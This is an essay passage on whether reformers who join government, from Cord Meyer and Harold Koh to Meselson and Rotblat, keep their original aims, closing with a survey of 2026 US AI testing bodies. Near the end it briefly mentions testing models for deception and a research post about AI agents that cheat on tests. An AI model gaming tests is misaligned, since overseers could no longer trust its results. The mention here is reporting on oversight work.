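Meyer may have brought the same conviction to covert action that he had brought to world government. One veteran of those all-night meetings told Miller that Meyer had always had "a streak of fanaticism", then softened this to say that he was dogmatic.

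### Harold Koh and the drone program

Koh began as a critic of presidents. As a young professor at Yale, he wrote about why they nearly always win disputes over foreign affairs, and he took a case to the Supreme Court for Haitian refugees whom the government was holding at Guantánamo Bay. In 2008, as dean of Yale Law School, he told a House panel that the next administration should end excessive secrecy and abandon "claims of unfettered executive power" (Los Angeles Times, *Obama advisor who had decried 'war on terror' now defends drones*, 2013). The next year he became Legal Adviser at the State Department, a diplomatic post that also involves advising on the use of force. He had run the department's human rights bureau under President Clinton, so he knew what working in government was like.

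In March 2010, Harold Koh defended targeted killing in a speech, *The Obama Administration and International Law* (Koh, 2010). He said that American strikes, including those by drones, complied with all applicable law. Conservative columnists mocked him for defending the killing of suspected terrorists after being outraged when President Bush locked them up. His former allies were angrier. In 2015, critics at New York University's law school circulated a statement of no confidence in him (*Statement of No Confidence in Harold H. Koh*, reproduced by Above the Law, 2015). They accused him of helping to bring about the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen, in Yemen in 2011. Among other evidence, they cited a report that Koh had wanted to lay out the case against al-Aulaqi publicly before the strike.

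That detail can also count in Koh's favor, because a lawyer who wants the government to explain itself before it kills someone still objects to secrecy, even if he has accepted the killing. Koh's earlier criticism had mostly concerned detention, torture, the invasion of Iraq and presidential power. A person can oppose all of those and still think that the laws of war permit attacks on enemy fighters. When a colleague was surprised that a pacifist would defend drones, Koh replied that he had never been a pacifist.

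### What a government lawyer owes the client

Koh answers his critics most fully in *On Academic Lawyers in the U.S. Government* (2024). The paper builds on a defense by Walter Dellinger, a law professor who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in the 1990s. Dellinger argued that a professor in government may properly take a different position from the one he took as a scholar, because he may have learned something and because he has a duty to work from earlier officials' opinions. A new judge likewise follows the court's precedents even when she would have decided them differently.

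Koh adds that a government lawyer speaks for a client and usually needs other agencies' approval for what he says. Those agencies were still reviewing the end of his 2010 speech when he began giving it. A colleague handed him the final text partway through, and he read the passage on drones without having seen its final wording. Some listeners thought he looked uncomfortable with the policy, but he says he was uncomfortable because he was reading an unfamiliar text.

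If a lawyer makes public statements out of duty, they are poor evidence of what he believes. The same is true when Ruth defends her agency's AI program at a conference. Her friends would learn more from what she argues in private or says after she leaves the job.

By that measure Koh did not simply give in. Two Lawfare posts by the journalist Benjamin Wittes are mostly critical of him, but Wittes (2011), in *Paul Starobin on Harold Koh*, says Koh fought for his positions inside the administration so tenaciously that he caused serious friction. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Human Rights Defender Now Fights For U.S. Policy* (2011), three people who clashed with him say he wouldn't take no for an answer and threatened to bring in the secretary of state. Koh does advise government lawyers to hold back on one issue to keep their influence on another, which is how people fall into the effectiveness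 trap, but he doesn't seem to have kept quiet himself.

Koh admits to one change of mind on this subject. In 1994, he and nine other professors criticized Dellinger for advising that President Clinton could send troops to Haiti. Koh heard Dellinger defend himself in person and doubted the defense. After about ten years in government, he decided that Dellinger was right about the lawyer's role. He may have learned this from experience, but the conclusion also suits anyone in his position. Wittes's main complaint is that before 2009 Koh attacked the Bush administration's lawyers without making the same allowance for their role.

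### Koh and "hostilities" in Libya

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw American forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya to protect civilians from Muammar Qadhafi's army. The operation continued past the sixtieth day, May 20, without authorization.

That June, Koh testified to the Senate that the operation did not amount to hostilities as the law meant the word (Koh 2011, *Libya and War Powers*). Congress had never defined the term. In 1975 one of his predecessors had taken it to mean that American units were actively exchanging fire with an enemy. Koh said that the mission in Libya was narrow, that Americans were playing a supporting role under NATO, and that none had died. He later pointed out that American forces dropped less than 1% of the munitions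 there that they had dropped in Kosovo.

Lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments disagreed with Koh. In a written reply to a senator, *Questions for the Record* (Koh, 2011), he accepted that American forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya for purposes of international law. A House committee had explained in 1973 that it chose "hostilities" because it was somewhat broader than "armed conflict". By that reasoning, an operation that counts as an armed conflict should count as hostilities too. Koh thought the committee's report gave no clear direction on what either term meant.

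He hadn't abandoned the principle he used to defend. As Lawfare noted, he affirmed in his answers that Congress may generally set a 60-day limit, and in his testimony he asked the Senate to vote for the operation. But the limit restrains presidents much less if a bombing campaign can be exempt from it.

Duty to a client can't explain this opinion, because Koh rejected that explanation. When the journalist Paul Starobin asked whether he would have said the same as an outsider with John McCain as president, Koh said yes (Wittes 2011, *Paul Starobin Responds on Harold Koh*). He told an audience of law students, "I never say anything I don't believe. Why should I? I have tenure." In 2024 he wrote that his views on all key issues had remained almost entirely unchanged over five decades. Wittes thinks Koh was deceiving himself about Libya.

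Koh may have learned in Washington that Congress often can't pass laws. Opinio Juris' *Harold Koh's Keynote Speech at University of Virginia* (2012) reports him saying that he had assumed it could until he worked there. Someone who has seen this might give presidents more room to act than Koh did as a professor.

Koh had also spent his career defending human rights and limits on presidents, and in Libya the two conflicted. He writes that he chose the reading that supported saving tens of thousands of lives. Perhaps he had always cared more about protecting civilians and had never had to choose before. Ruth might learn the same about herself if a safety test she wanted would delay a system that could stop a cyberattack on hospitals. She would feel that she had only discovered her priorities, though her friends would think they had changed.

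It is still hard to believe that Koh, as a professor in 1990, would have accepted his own later argument from a president he distrusted. If this was drift, it was narrow, since he has gone on to campaign to end what he calls America's forever war. He also writes that a government lawyer can do the right thing and later regret, as a scholar, having helped presidents to act alone.

### Timothy Edgar among the intelligence agencies

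Timothy Edgar was a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against government surveillance. In 2006 he became the first deputy in a new privacy office under the director of national intelligence. Edgar (2017) recalls in *A Mini-Symposium on "Beyond Snowden"* that the others at his first meeting named the CIA, the NSA and the FBI as their previous employers, and that some looked surprised when he said "ACLU". The government was paying him to raise objections, so his job was closer to what Ruth hoped for than Meyer's or Koh's was.

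In his book *Beyond Snowden* (Brookings, 2017), he describes what changed. At the ACLU he had argued from hypothetical cases because the real programs were secret. Inside, he found that the agencies were doing more than he had imagined in his most alarming scenarios. He was just as surprised by how seriously everyone took the rules. His view of the agencies shifted both against them and in their favor, which by the excess test is a sign of learning.

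After Edward Snowden leaked secret NSA documents in 2013, President Obama appointed the law professor Geoffrey Stone to a group that reviewed the agency's programs. Stone was deeply sceptical at first but came away believing that the NSA had a high degree of integrity. He blamed its excesses on the presidents, legislators and judges who had permitted them, but still called for major reforms. Stone had never worked at the NSA, yet he reached an opinion similar to Edgar's, so Edgar's view doesn't look like a mere product of spending years among intelligence officers.

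Edgar's job also narrowed what he noticed. He checked whether programs followed rules that Congress and officials had mostly written in the 1970s to prevent spying on Americans. He says this caused him to miss how the programs affected everyone else's privacy, and how that in turn affected Americans whose data now crossed borders. In The Next Web's *My time at the White House* (2017), he recalls that people in government took for granted that only the privacy of American citizens and residents mattered. He kept his original aim, but he pursued it by asking whether programs were legal and stopped considering whether the law itself was good.

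In 2009 Edgar moved to the White House as its first director of privacy and civil liberties, hoping that Obama would rein in surveillance. Obama continued the programs and expanded some of them. Edgar worked as a lawyer in the intelligence director's office again from November 2010 to December 2012, according to Brown University (2022), where he now teaches. He formally left government in June 2013, a few days before newspapers published the first of Snowden's documents.

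Edgar is proud that he and his colleagues brought legally doubtful programs under the supervision of Congress and the courts. He says this also helped the agencies survive the scandal over the 2013 leaks, so the safeguards had made the programs easier to defend as well as more lawful. But within about two years of the leaks, the government had given foreigners some privacy protection and Congress had ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edgar thinks these reforms were more significant than anything he achieved inside government. He says that needing a leak to bring them about was a failure of leadership, and partly his own failure.

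His wider view of privacy returned around the time he left. By the exit test, this suggests that the job had been holding it back. It is hard to be sure, because he left in the same month as the Snowden leaks. But he had worked on many of the programs, so he learned little about them from Snowden's documents. The difference was that people outside the United States began asking about their own privacy, and he was free to join the discussion.

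By 2017 he wanted officials to get a warrant before searching the NSA's foreign surveillance data for an American's name. They had run more than 30,000 such searches in 2016. He also wanted stronger privacy protections for everyone, technical staff for the court that supervises surveillance, and encrypted searches that would let analysts look for a target while exposing less of other people's data. He insisted on the term "mass surveillance", which annoyed his former colleagues, but he rejected any comparison between the NSA and the East German secret police and considered the NSA's work essential to national security.

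### Three careers side by side

| | Aim before the job | What changed before entry | What changed afterward | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer | A limited world federation to prevent atomic war | His view of communists and probably his hope of federation | Acceptance of secret influence and of agency review of a critical book | Learning before entry, then drift over methods |
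| Koh | Human rights and limits on presidents' power to make war | No clear change | A narrow reading of "hostilities" and more sympathy for government lawyers | Professional duty on drones; a clash between his own aims on Libya |
| Edgar | Protecting privacy from surveillance | No clear change | Respect for how staff followed rules, and a narrower idea of whose privacy counted | Learning, plus a narrowing that mostly ended when he left |

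All three men could say at the end that their aims had not changed. Meyer still spoke of peace, Koh of human rights and Edgar of privacy. The changes were mostly in how they pursued those aims and which cases they thought the aims covered.

Edgar, whose job was to object, seems to have stayed closest to his original outlook, while Meyer, who ran secret operations, seems to have moved furthest from his. Their work may have caused this difference. But Meyer also stayed for 26 years and Edgar for about seven, and someone who accepts a job running covert operations may already differ from someone who accepts a job checking them. One person in each position is too few to separate these explanations.

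The three careers also don't show how often reformers change, partly because writers notice a dramatic reversal more readily than a quiet career. There is no comparison group either. Most of the young veterans who had cheered Meyer never joined the CIA, but Miller says that they too lost interest in their committee once they had jobs and families. Some of the change in Meyer that looks like the agency's influence may be a change that many American liberals went through between 1946 and 1972.

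Koh and Edgar had universities to go to afterward, and as lawyers they were used to arguing for a client. An AI researcher like Ruth has no such tradition to explain why her public position has changed, and she may find it harder to defend a policy all day without starting to believe in it. To guard against a change like Meyer's, she could write down in her first week which methods she would refuse to use, even against a dangerous rival, since a list of her goals would not reveal that kind of change.

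## Who kept the aim they came with?

Matthew Meselson, Joseph Rotblat and Herbert York all worked in or close to American weapons programs and later campaigned for arms control. Only Rotblat clearly arrived with an aim and kept it, so the three are weaker evidence than they seem that people can do such work without coming to think like the institution. Meselson found his aim after the government gave him a clearance, and York spent years developing nuclear weapons before he became a critic of the arms race.

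### Meselson and the cheap weapon

In 1963 Meselson was a 33-year-old Harvard biologist, already known for showing how DNA copies itself. A colleague got him a summer job at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He says in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, that he came to the subject "purely by accident". His laboratory could run without him that summer, and a friend had a beautiful house in Washington. The agency asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them, so he asked to look at chemical and biological weapons instead.

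His clearance gave him access to the CIA, which had suspicions about foreign programs but little hard knowledge. It also got him into Fort Detrick, the army's biological warfare research center in Maryland, where a colonel showed him a seven-story building with fake windows. The colonel told him the army made anthrax spores there because they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs.

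Meselson soon decided that anthrax's low price was the best reason to stop the program. The United States had a huge nuclear arsenal, so anthrax would add little to its power. Few other countries could afford nuclear weapons, but many could afford anthrax if American scientists showed them how well it worked. The United States could therefore lose its advantage over those countries by continuing the program.

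*Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a book chapter from the early 1970s, sets out his other objections. Germs take a day or more to make anyone ill, so they are of little use on a battlefield. They are best suited to surprise attacks on large populations, which the United States had no interest in making easier. Meselson also rejected the argument that the country had to develop germ weapons to defend itself against them. He said that nobody could vaccinate people against every germ an enemy might choose, and that engineers could design masks and protective suits without making the weapons. He also thought the widespread revulsion at such weapons might be wiser than people knew.

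A general could have accepted all of Meselson's premises apart from that last point. Meselson assumed that policy should serve American security and that nuclear weapons deterred attack. Carol Cohn found that using the strategists' terms made her forget her own questions, but Meselson used similar terms to reach a conclusion the army didn't want.

Meselson doesn't seem to have been looking for reasons to be alarmed, either. In 1969 Congressman Richard McCarthy asked him about the army's plan to send old poison gas across the country by train. Meselson said that if the cargo was something like mustard gas, there should be little danger with reasonable precautions. He became worried only when he learned that it included 12,000 tons of nerve-gas bombs.

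He is a weaker counterexample to absorption than he looks, though, because he had no earlier aim for the job to change. His agency existed to limit weapons and was looking for ideas, so agreeing with his colleagues meant opposing the anthrax program. He toured Fort Detrick but never worked there, and nobody there decided whether he got promoted. A scientist who had joined Fort Detrick hoping to shut it down would be a closer match for Ruth.

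### From a forgotten report to the president

At first Meselson's argument had no effect. The report he wrote for the agency seems to have been "filed away someplace and probably forgotten", according to the chapter. He had used a lot of secret information to give the report authority, and he later thought this had weakened it by limiting who could read it. The agency's director suggested that the White House look into the subject, but the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied that his staff were too busy. Meselson's papers gained readers when West Germany asked for authority to fire American chemical weapons stored on its soil, which brought the subject before the secretaries of state and defense.

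Meselson went back to Harvard, stayed on as a consultant and by his own estimate spent at least a quarter of his time on the issue. For three years he feared that publicity would interest other governments in the weapons. By 1966 American forces were using herbicides and tear gas on a huge scale in Vietnam, and he decided silence was doing more harm than publicity would. He and a Harvard colleague, John Edsall, organized a petition for a full review of policy. They approached moderate scientists first, expecting liberals to follow. About 5,000 scientists had signed by February 1967, but President Johnson seems to have ignored them.

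An army accident then helped his cause. In March 1968 nerve gas drifted away from a test site in Utah, and within three days more than 6,000 sheep were dead. The army at first denied it had been testing anything and took fourteen months to admit the whole story. By February 1969 two television networks had broadcast documentaries about chemical and biological weapons.

Meselson's most useful ally was Henry Kissinger, who had worked in the next building at Harvard. They ate lunch in the same place and complained to each other during their divorces. After Richard Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, they ran into each other at Boston's airport. Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also got to know congressional aides and briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed session. Nixon ordered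 a review in late May 1969. On November 25 he renounced biological warfare completely and promised that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals.

### Was Meselson decisive?

Ashton Carter, a former defense secretary, has said that Meselson is responsible "more than any other person in the world" for the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that followed. But Carter said this at a symposium in Meselson's honor, according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018), and a speaker there would not be expected to list the treaty's other causes.

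Nixon had several other reasons to act. The buildup had happened under Kennedy and Johnson, so he could end it without admitting a mistake. During the review, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut all the money for developing offensive chemical and biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* adds that the United States was under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam, and that defense planners may have feared that poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". That fear is very close to Meselson's argument, and he may have persuaded the planners, or they may have thought of it themselves. He took no direct part in the formal review, but he circulated papers and organized conferences while it went on.

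The weapons were also easy to give up. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the armed services in them, because commanders couldn't predict how many people an attack would infect.

There is better evidence that Meselson influenced a smaller decision. Nixon's announcement had left the status of toxins unclear. Toxins are poisons that living things make, though chemists can make some too. According to Meselson, the military chiefs wanted to keep toxins, the State Department wanted to give them all up, and Kissinger recommended a compromise that would allow those made by chemists. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing for a complete ban. On the night of the decision, Kissinger couldn't find his copy and telephoned a mutual friend to look for another. Nixon chose the complete ban.

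Kissinger later told Meselson that the only section of the paper that had mattered to the president was the one about the president's credibility. It included a question taken from a newspaper editorial, about how he could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. Meselson had almost left such material out because he saw himself as a scientific adviser. Meselson was probably decisive on toxins, then, but the evidence is his own memory of what Kissinger told him. He was one of several influences on the larger decision.

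### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came with the British team in early 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He went only because he believed that if Hitler got a bomb, the Allies would need one to deter him from using it.

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, that he felt this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day. But he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. Late that year he learned Germany had abandoned its project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

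The general's remark in the spring was probably not enough by itself to make him leave, since he stayed for about nine more months, until the one fact that justified his work had changed. Neither he nor his employers controlled that fact, so he couldn't easily convince himself that the job was still unfinished. Some accounts, including one in The Independent, give more weight to the remark.

Rotblat asked why others who had joined because of Germany did not leave. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and thought they should join the debate about its use only after the first test. The test took place on July 16, 1945, which left three weeks for that debate before the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

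Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to take up the issue once it was over. A smaller group agreed with Rotblat that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. They went along with it without changing their minds, like the Vietnam doubters who kept quiet to protect their influence. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

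Not everyone who stayed had drifted from their original aim. In *Reflections on a Career in Physics* (2003), Herbert York recalls that the motive was fear of Germany before Pearl Harbor and purely to win the war afterward. A physicist who joined in 1943 to help defeat both Germany and Japan still had the war against Japan as a reason to stay after Germany surrendered in 1945. Rotblat had come from Poland by way of Britain, so the war in the Pacific may have meant less to him.

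York's own war work shows how a technical problem can crowd out a larger question, since he could do the job well without asking where the bombs would fall. He was at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where huge machines separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the rest. He could adjust them to produce purer uranium or more of it, but not both. In *Interview with Herbert F. York* (Palevsky, 2007), he recalls asking his boss, Ernest Lawrence, how much purity was worth. Lawrence brought him a slip of paper listing how much uranium a bomb would need at each of a few levels of purity. York plotted a curve from the numbers and set the machines to produce as many bombs' worth as possible.

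Rotblat kept his independence but lost any influence over the project. Security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the conversations in their file were invented, and the intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore couldn't learn from his example, and the project continued. He gained influence later through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

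In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race. But if Rotblat had died in 1950, the official explanation would still have been that he left because of his wife. Someone else could have left for the same reason, used a similar excuse and never written about it. Rotblat also refused to make himself an example, writing forty years later that he couldn't guarantee he would not behave the same way again in a similar war.

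### Why scientists in Chicago spoke up

In June 1945 seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the government a report urging it to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before considering its use against Japan. They argued that with a surprise attack the United States would lose the world's trust and start an arms race, and that American cities would be especially vulnerable in a nuclear war. Like Meselson, they based their case on national security. Within a week four senior scientists, including the heads of Los Alamos and of the Chicago project, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

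Chicago and Los Alamos had the same enemy, the same employer and similar secrecy rules, so these don't explain why the report came from Chicago. Workload may explain much of it, because people rushing to meet a deadline can easily put off a discussion that might make the deadline pointless. Chicago had built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and had finished most of its urgent work by 1945, while Los Alamos was hurrying to have a bomb ready to test that July.

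Selection may also explain part of the difference, because Franck, at least, had arrived prepared to object. He had publicly resigned his professorship in Germany in 1933 in protest at the Nazis' anti-Jewish laws, and he had agreed to work in Chicago on condition that he could give senior officials his views on the bomb's use if the United States got one first.

In July the Chicago laboratory's managers polled 150 of its scientists, and most of them didn't reach Franck's conclusion either, even with more time to think. The most popular option, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Only 26% chose a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives watching.

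### York's slow change

Herbert York became the first head of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952, when he was 30. He later advised several presidents on arms control and led the American side in negotiations to ban nuclear tests. Obituaries disagree about when he changed. The Los Angeles Times' *Herbert York dies at 87; scientist and arms-control leader* describes arms control as a pursuit he began after the Second World War and returned to repeatedly. The Week's *Herbert York* cites the New York Times for the view that he gradually grew uneasy as he rose and became an activist in the 1960s.

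His own memories support the slower version. He told Palevsky that people at Livermore didn't talk about the Cold War, because foreign policy was the government's business. He once proposed tests leading to a bomb of perhaps fifty megatons, bigger than any so far, but was stopped when word came back that President Eisenhower thought the bombs were too big already. He probably wouldn't have proposed those tests if he had been trying to limit nuclear weapons since 1945.

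In 1958 York left Livermore for the Pentagon. He also joined the president's science advisers, who had to judge whether a test ban would be in the national interest. The others thought it would. York held back because he didn't think scientists should decide the question. He was told, "You're all we've got." He moved to the University of California, San Diego, in 1961. By 1970 he was warning in his book *Race to Oblivion* that looking only for technical solutions would make the country steadily less safe. The Arms Control Association's *Herbert York (1921-2009)* quotes the passage.

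In between, York had learned, among other things, that the breakthroughs hadn't come. He told Palevsky that everyone believed in them when Livermore opened, but that twenty years later he no longer did. He had also left a weapons laboratory for a university and a seat on an arms control committee. If Ruth's friends suspect that she got her views on China from her colleagues, they should also ask whether York got his views on the arms race from his new colleagues.

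York passes that check fairly well, because his later opinions didn't all move in the direction his new colleagues would have liked. Shortly before he became the chief test-ban negotiator, he wrote to the defense secretary that a ban would be safe on technical grounds but wouldn't last. He predicted that American security officials would never stop worrying about what the other side might be doing. Officials at the arms control agency objected to his appointment because of that letter. He also thought that the United States should have tried to avoid developing the hydrogen bomb, but that the attempt would have failed and might have made the arms race worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Herbert York, A-bomb physicist, 87* (2009) quotes him praising the wartime project because "we ended the war".

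York most likely changed his mind slowly, starting while he was still in government, and leaving made it easier to think the matter through and publish his conclusions. His case shows that people can spend years building weapons and still change their outlook later. It doesn't show how to keep an aim, since he seems to have had no such aim at Livermore.

### What the others had that Meyer and Ball lacked

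People who kept their independence may have shared something that was missing in officials who came to think like their agency. The table leaves out York, who had no early aim to keep, and includes three officials who were less successful at restraining the government.

| | Job to return to | Narrow, testable aim | Argued in the agency's terms | Fixed point at which to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
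| Meselson | Harvard | Yes, but formed inside | Yes | End of the summer, though he kept consulting |
| Rotblat | Liverpool University | Yes, deter a German bomb | Had no chance to | Yes, the end of the German threat |
| Franck | University of Chicago | Yes, no surprise attack | Yes | No, but a promised hearing |
| Ball | Law | Yes, stop the escalation | Yes | No |
| Koh | Yale | No, human rights and limits on presidents | Yes | None known |
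| Meyer | No, he had given up his doctorate | No, prevent atomic war | Yes | No |

Having another job clearly isn't enough to keep someone's original aim intact. Harold Koh had tenure at Yale and still argued that the Libya bombing was exempt from the limit he had defended. Another job probably helps, though, since Meselson could challenge the army for years without risking his salary.

People in both groups could argue in the agency's own terms. George Ball predicted how many American troops would end up in Vietnam, Franck's group warned of the danger to American cities, and both lost. Meselson's argument succeeded when the president had political reasons to agree and the armed services had little use for biological weapons. Learning to argue this way would help Ruth get a hearing, but it won't protect her own views, since Cord Meyer could defend covert action in the same terms.

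A narrow aim looks more useful. Meyer could believe that almost anything the CIA did against the Soviet Union helped to prevent atomic war, so he never had to notice that he had changed course. Rotblat wanted to deter Hitler, and he couldn't have told himself that a bomb for use against Japan was doing that. Ball also kept a narrow aim, but he failed to stop the war. So a narrow aim may help a person keep their convictions without giving them any more influence.

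Meselson and Rotblat each had a fixed point at which to leave, but only Rotblat left for good when it came. His departure is good evidence of independence, but he is only one case. All of these people were also included because of how their stories ended, which makes any pattern among them look stronger than it is.

### Who gets into the record

People who break with an institution have a reason to tell their story, so resistance looks more common than it is, and leaving looks like the usual way to resist. Someone who talked a general out of a reckless program in 1975 may still be unable to mention it, so staying inside looks less useful than it is. People whose views changed gradually may never notice the change, so drift is underreported.

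Published accounts could look much the same for two agencies where very different shares of reformers kept their aims. Suppose that of 100 reformers who join one agency, 20 keep their aims and leave in protest, 20 keep them and work quietly inside, and 60 adopt the agency's outlook. If half of the protesters publish their stories, the quiet ones can't, and one in twenty of the rest admits in print to having changed, a reader will find 13 accounts. Ten of them (77%) are by people who kept their aims, but the true share is 40%. Now suppose that at another agency 20 leave in protest, 60 work quietly inside, and 20 adopt the agency's outlook. At the same publication rates, the reader will find 11 accounts, 10 of them (91%) by people who kept their aims, and the true share is 80%.

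People can also misremember what they used to think. In a 1973 experiment, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their views on busing pupils to integrate schools. Some days later the students heard persuasive arguments for the other side, and many changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall their original answers, they tended to remember always holding their new opinion. If people can forget a change of opinion within days, a recruit could easily miss one that took ten years.

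Memory can also simplify how someone got results. In an interview at 94, Meselson said that most of what he wrote was for private circulation, and he advised people who want to control other weapons to go straight to the top. But the chapter from the early 1970s gives prominence to the petition, the press and the dead sheep. Anyone who relied only on the interview would probably overestimate the role of his friendship with Kissinger and underestimate that of public pressure.

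York's memory has gaps too. He said in 2003 that he had joined the wartime project in 1942, and a few months later that it was 1943. A better source for what he believed at Livermore is the letter of four or five pages he sent Washington every year about what the laboratory should do next. York told Palevsky in a 2004 interview that he wished he could get hold of those letters, but he thought they were probably all still classified.

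## Is this happening to people who joined government over AI risk?

Nobody knows how many people who joined government over AI risk have come to think like their agency. No survey asked them what they thought before they joined, and no panel study has followed them since. Nobody has even gathered informal records of their early views, such as old letters.

News reports, official documents and one prominent accusation describe how the US government's AI testing body has changed, how the administration removed one of its directors, and what some officials wanted to do about China. Changes in an institution are weak evidence about what its staff think, because a department can get new orders or lose a director without anyone changing their mind.

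### From safety institute to CAISSI

The testing body has had three names in three years. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, so working there is close to Ruth's situation, but the body is not an intelligence agency.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its new duties. CAISI would test AI systems for "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, assess the state of international competition, and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

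People losing control of an AI system isn't on the list. The closest it comes is "covert, malicious behavior", but only as a danger of using adversaries' AI. Someone like Ruth, who used to test models for deception, would look for such behavior in American models too. Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* that the new name marked a real change, from reducing long-term risk to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness first.

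The testing continued, though. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST (2026), companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

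On June 2 President Trump signed an order that gave intelligence officials a larger part in evaluating AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' early access to them. The three agencies must consult NIST's director about the process, but the order doesn't name NIST among those the NSA director must consult about a particular model.

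A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Some officials thought the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group.

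At least one report still came out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, covers a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. It found that the model was probably the most capable one that anyone could download, and about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. NIST (2026) released the findings on July 17 with a chart comparing the best American and Chinese models over time.

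Officials may have made an exception because the model was Chinese. In a letter of June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026) had just asked the White House to let CAISI publish, partly because it had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and had found security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Another possible explanation is that anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so a report on it would reveal no company's secrets, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might.

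In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, under its science adviser and its national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. By November the center had no permanent director, and ABC News, citing two former officials, reported that White House officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

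### Other agencies, and what outsiders can see

The center got its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a September 2026 order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office for the same reason, and its head said existing programs would continue uninterrupted. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the redesigned website named only two of the office's leaders. Spokespeople wouldn't confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for following a battle and commanding forces. So the new name changed little about the work, but it is now harder for outsiders to learn who is responsible for it.

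The task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That puts an intelligence chief in charge of assessing AI's dangers, a job the government once gave to a safety institute in the Commerce Department.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into AI systems, to AI security, such as protecting those systems from cyberattack. The shift isn't complete. A presidential memorandum of June 5 told national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The government also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities,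 a stronger restraint than anything in the order. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. So some of what safety-motivated recruits wanted is happening, but much of it out of public view and mainly for security reasons.

None of this shows what the staff believe. Suppose Ruth worked at CAISI in the summer of 2026 and spent 70% of her time on American models and 30% on Chinese ones. If her managers released only the Chinese results, all her published work would be about China. Her friends might think she was focused on adversaries, although she chose neither her assignments nor what to publish. NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the GLM-5.2 assessment under news. It also features a research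 post about AI agents that cheat on tests, so someone there evidently still works on models that misbehave.

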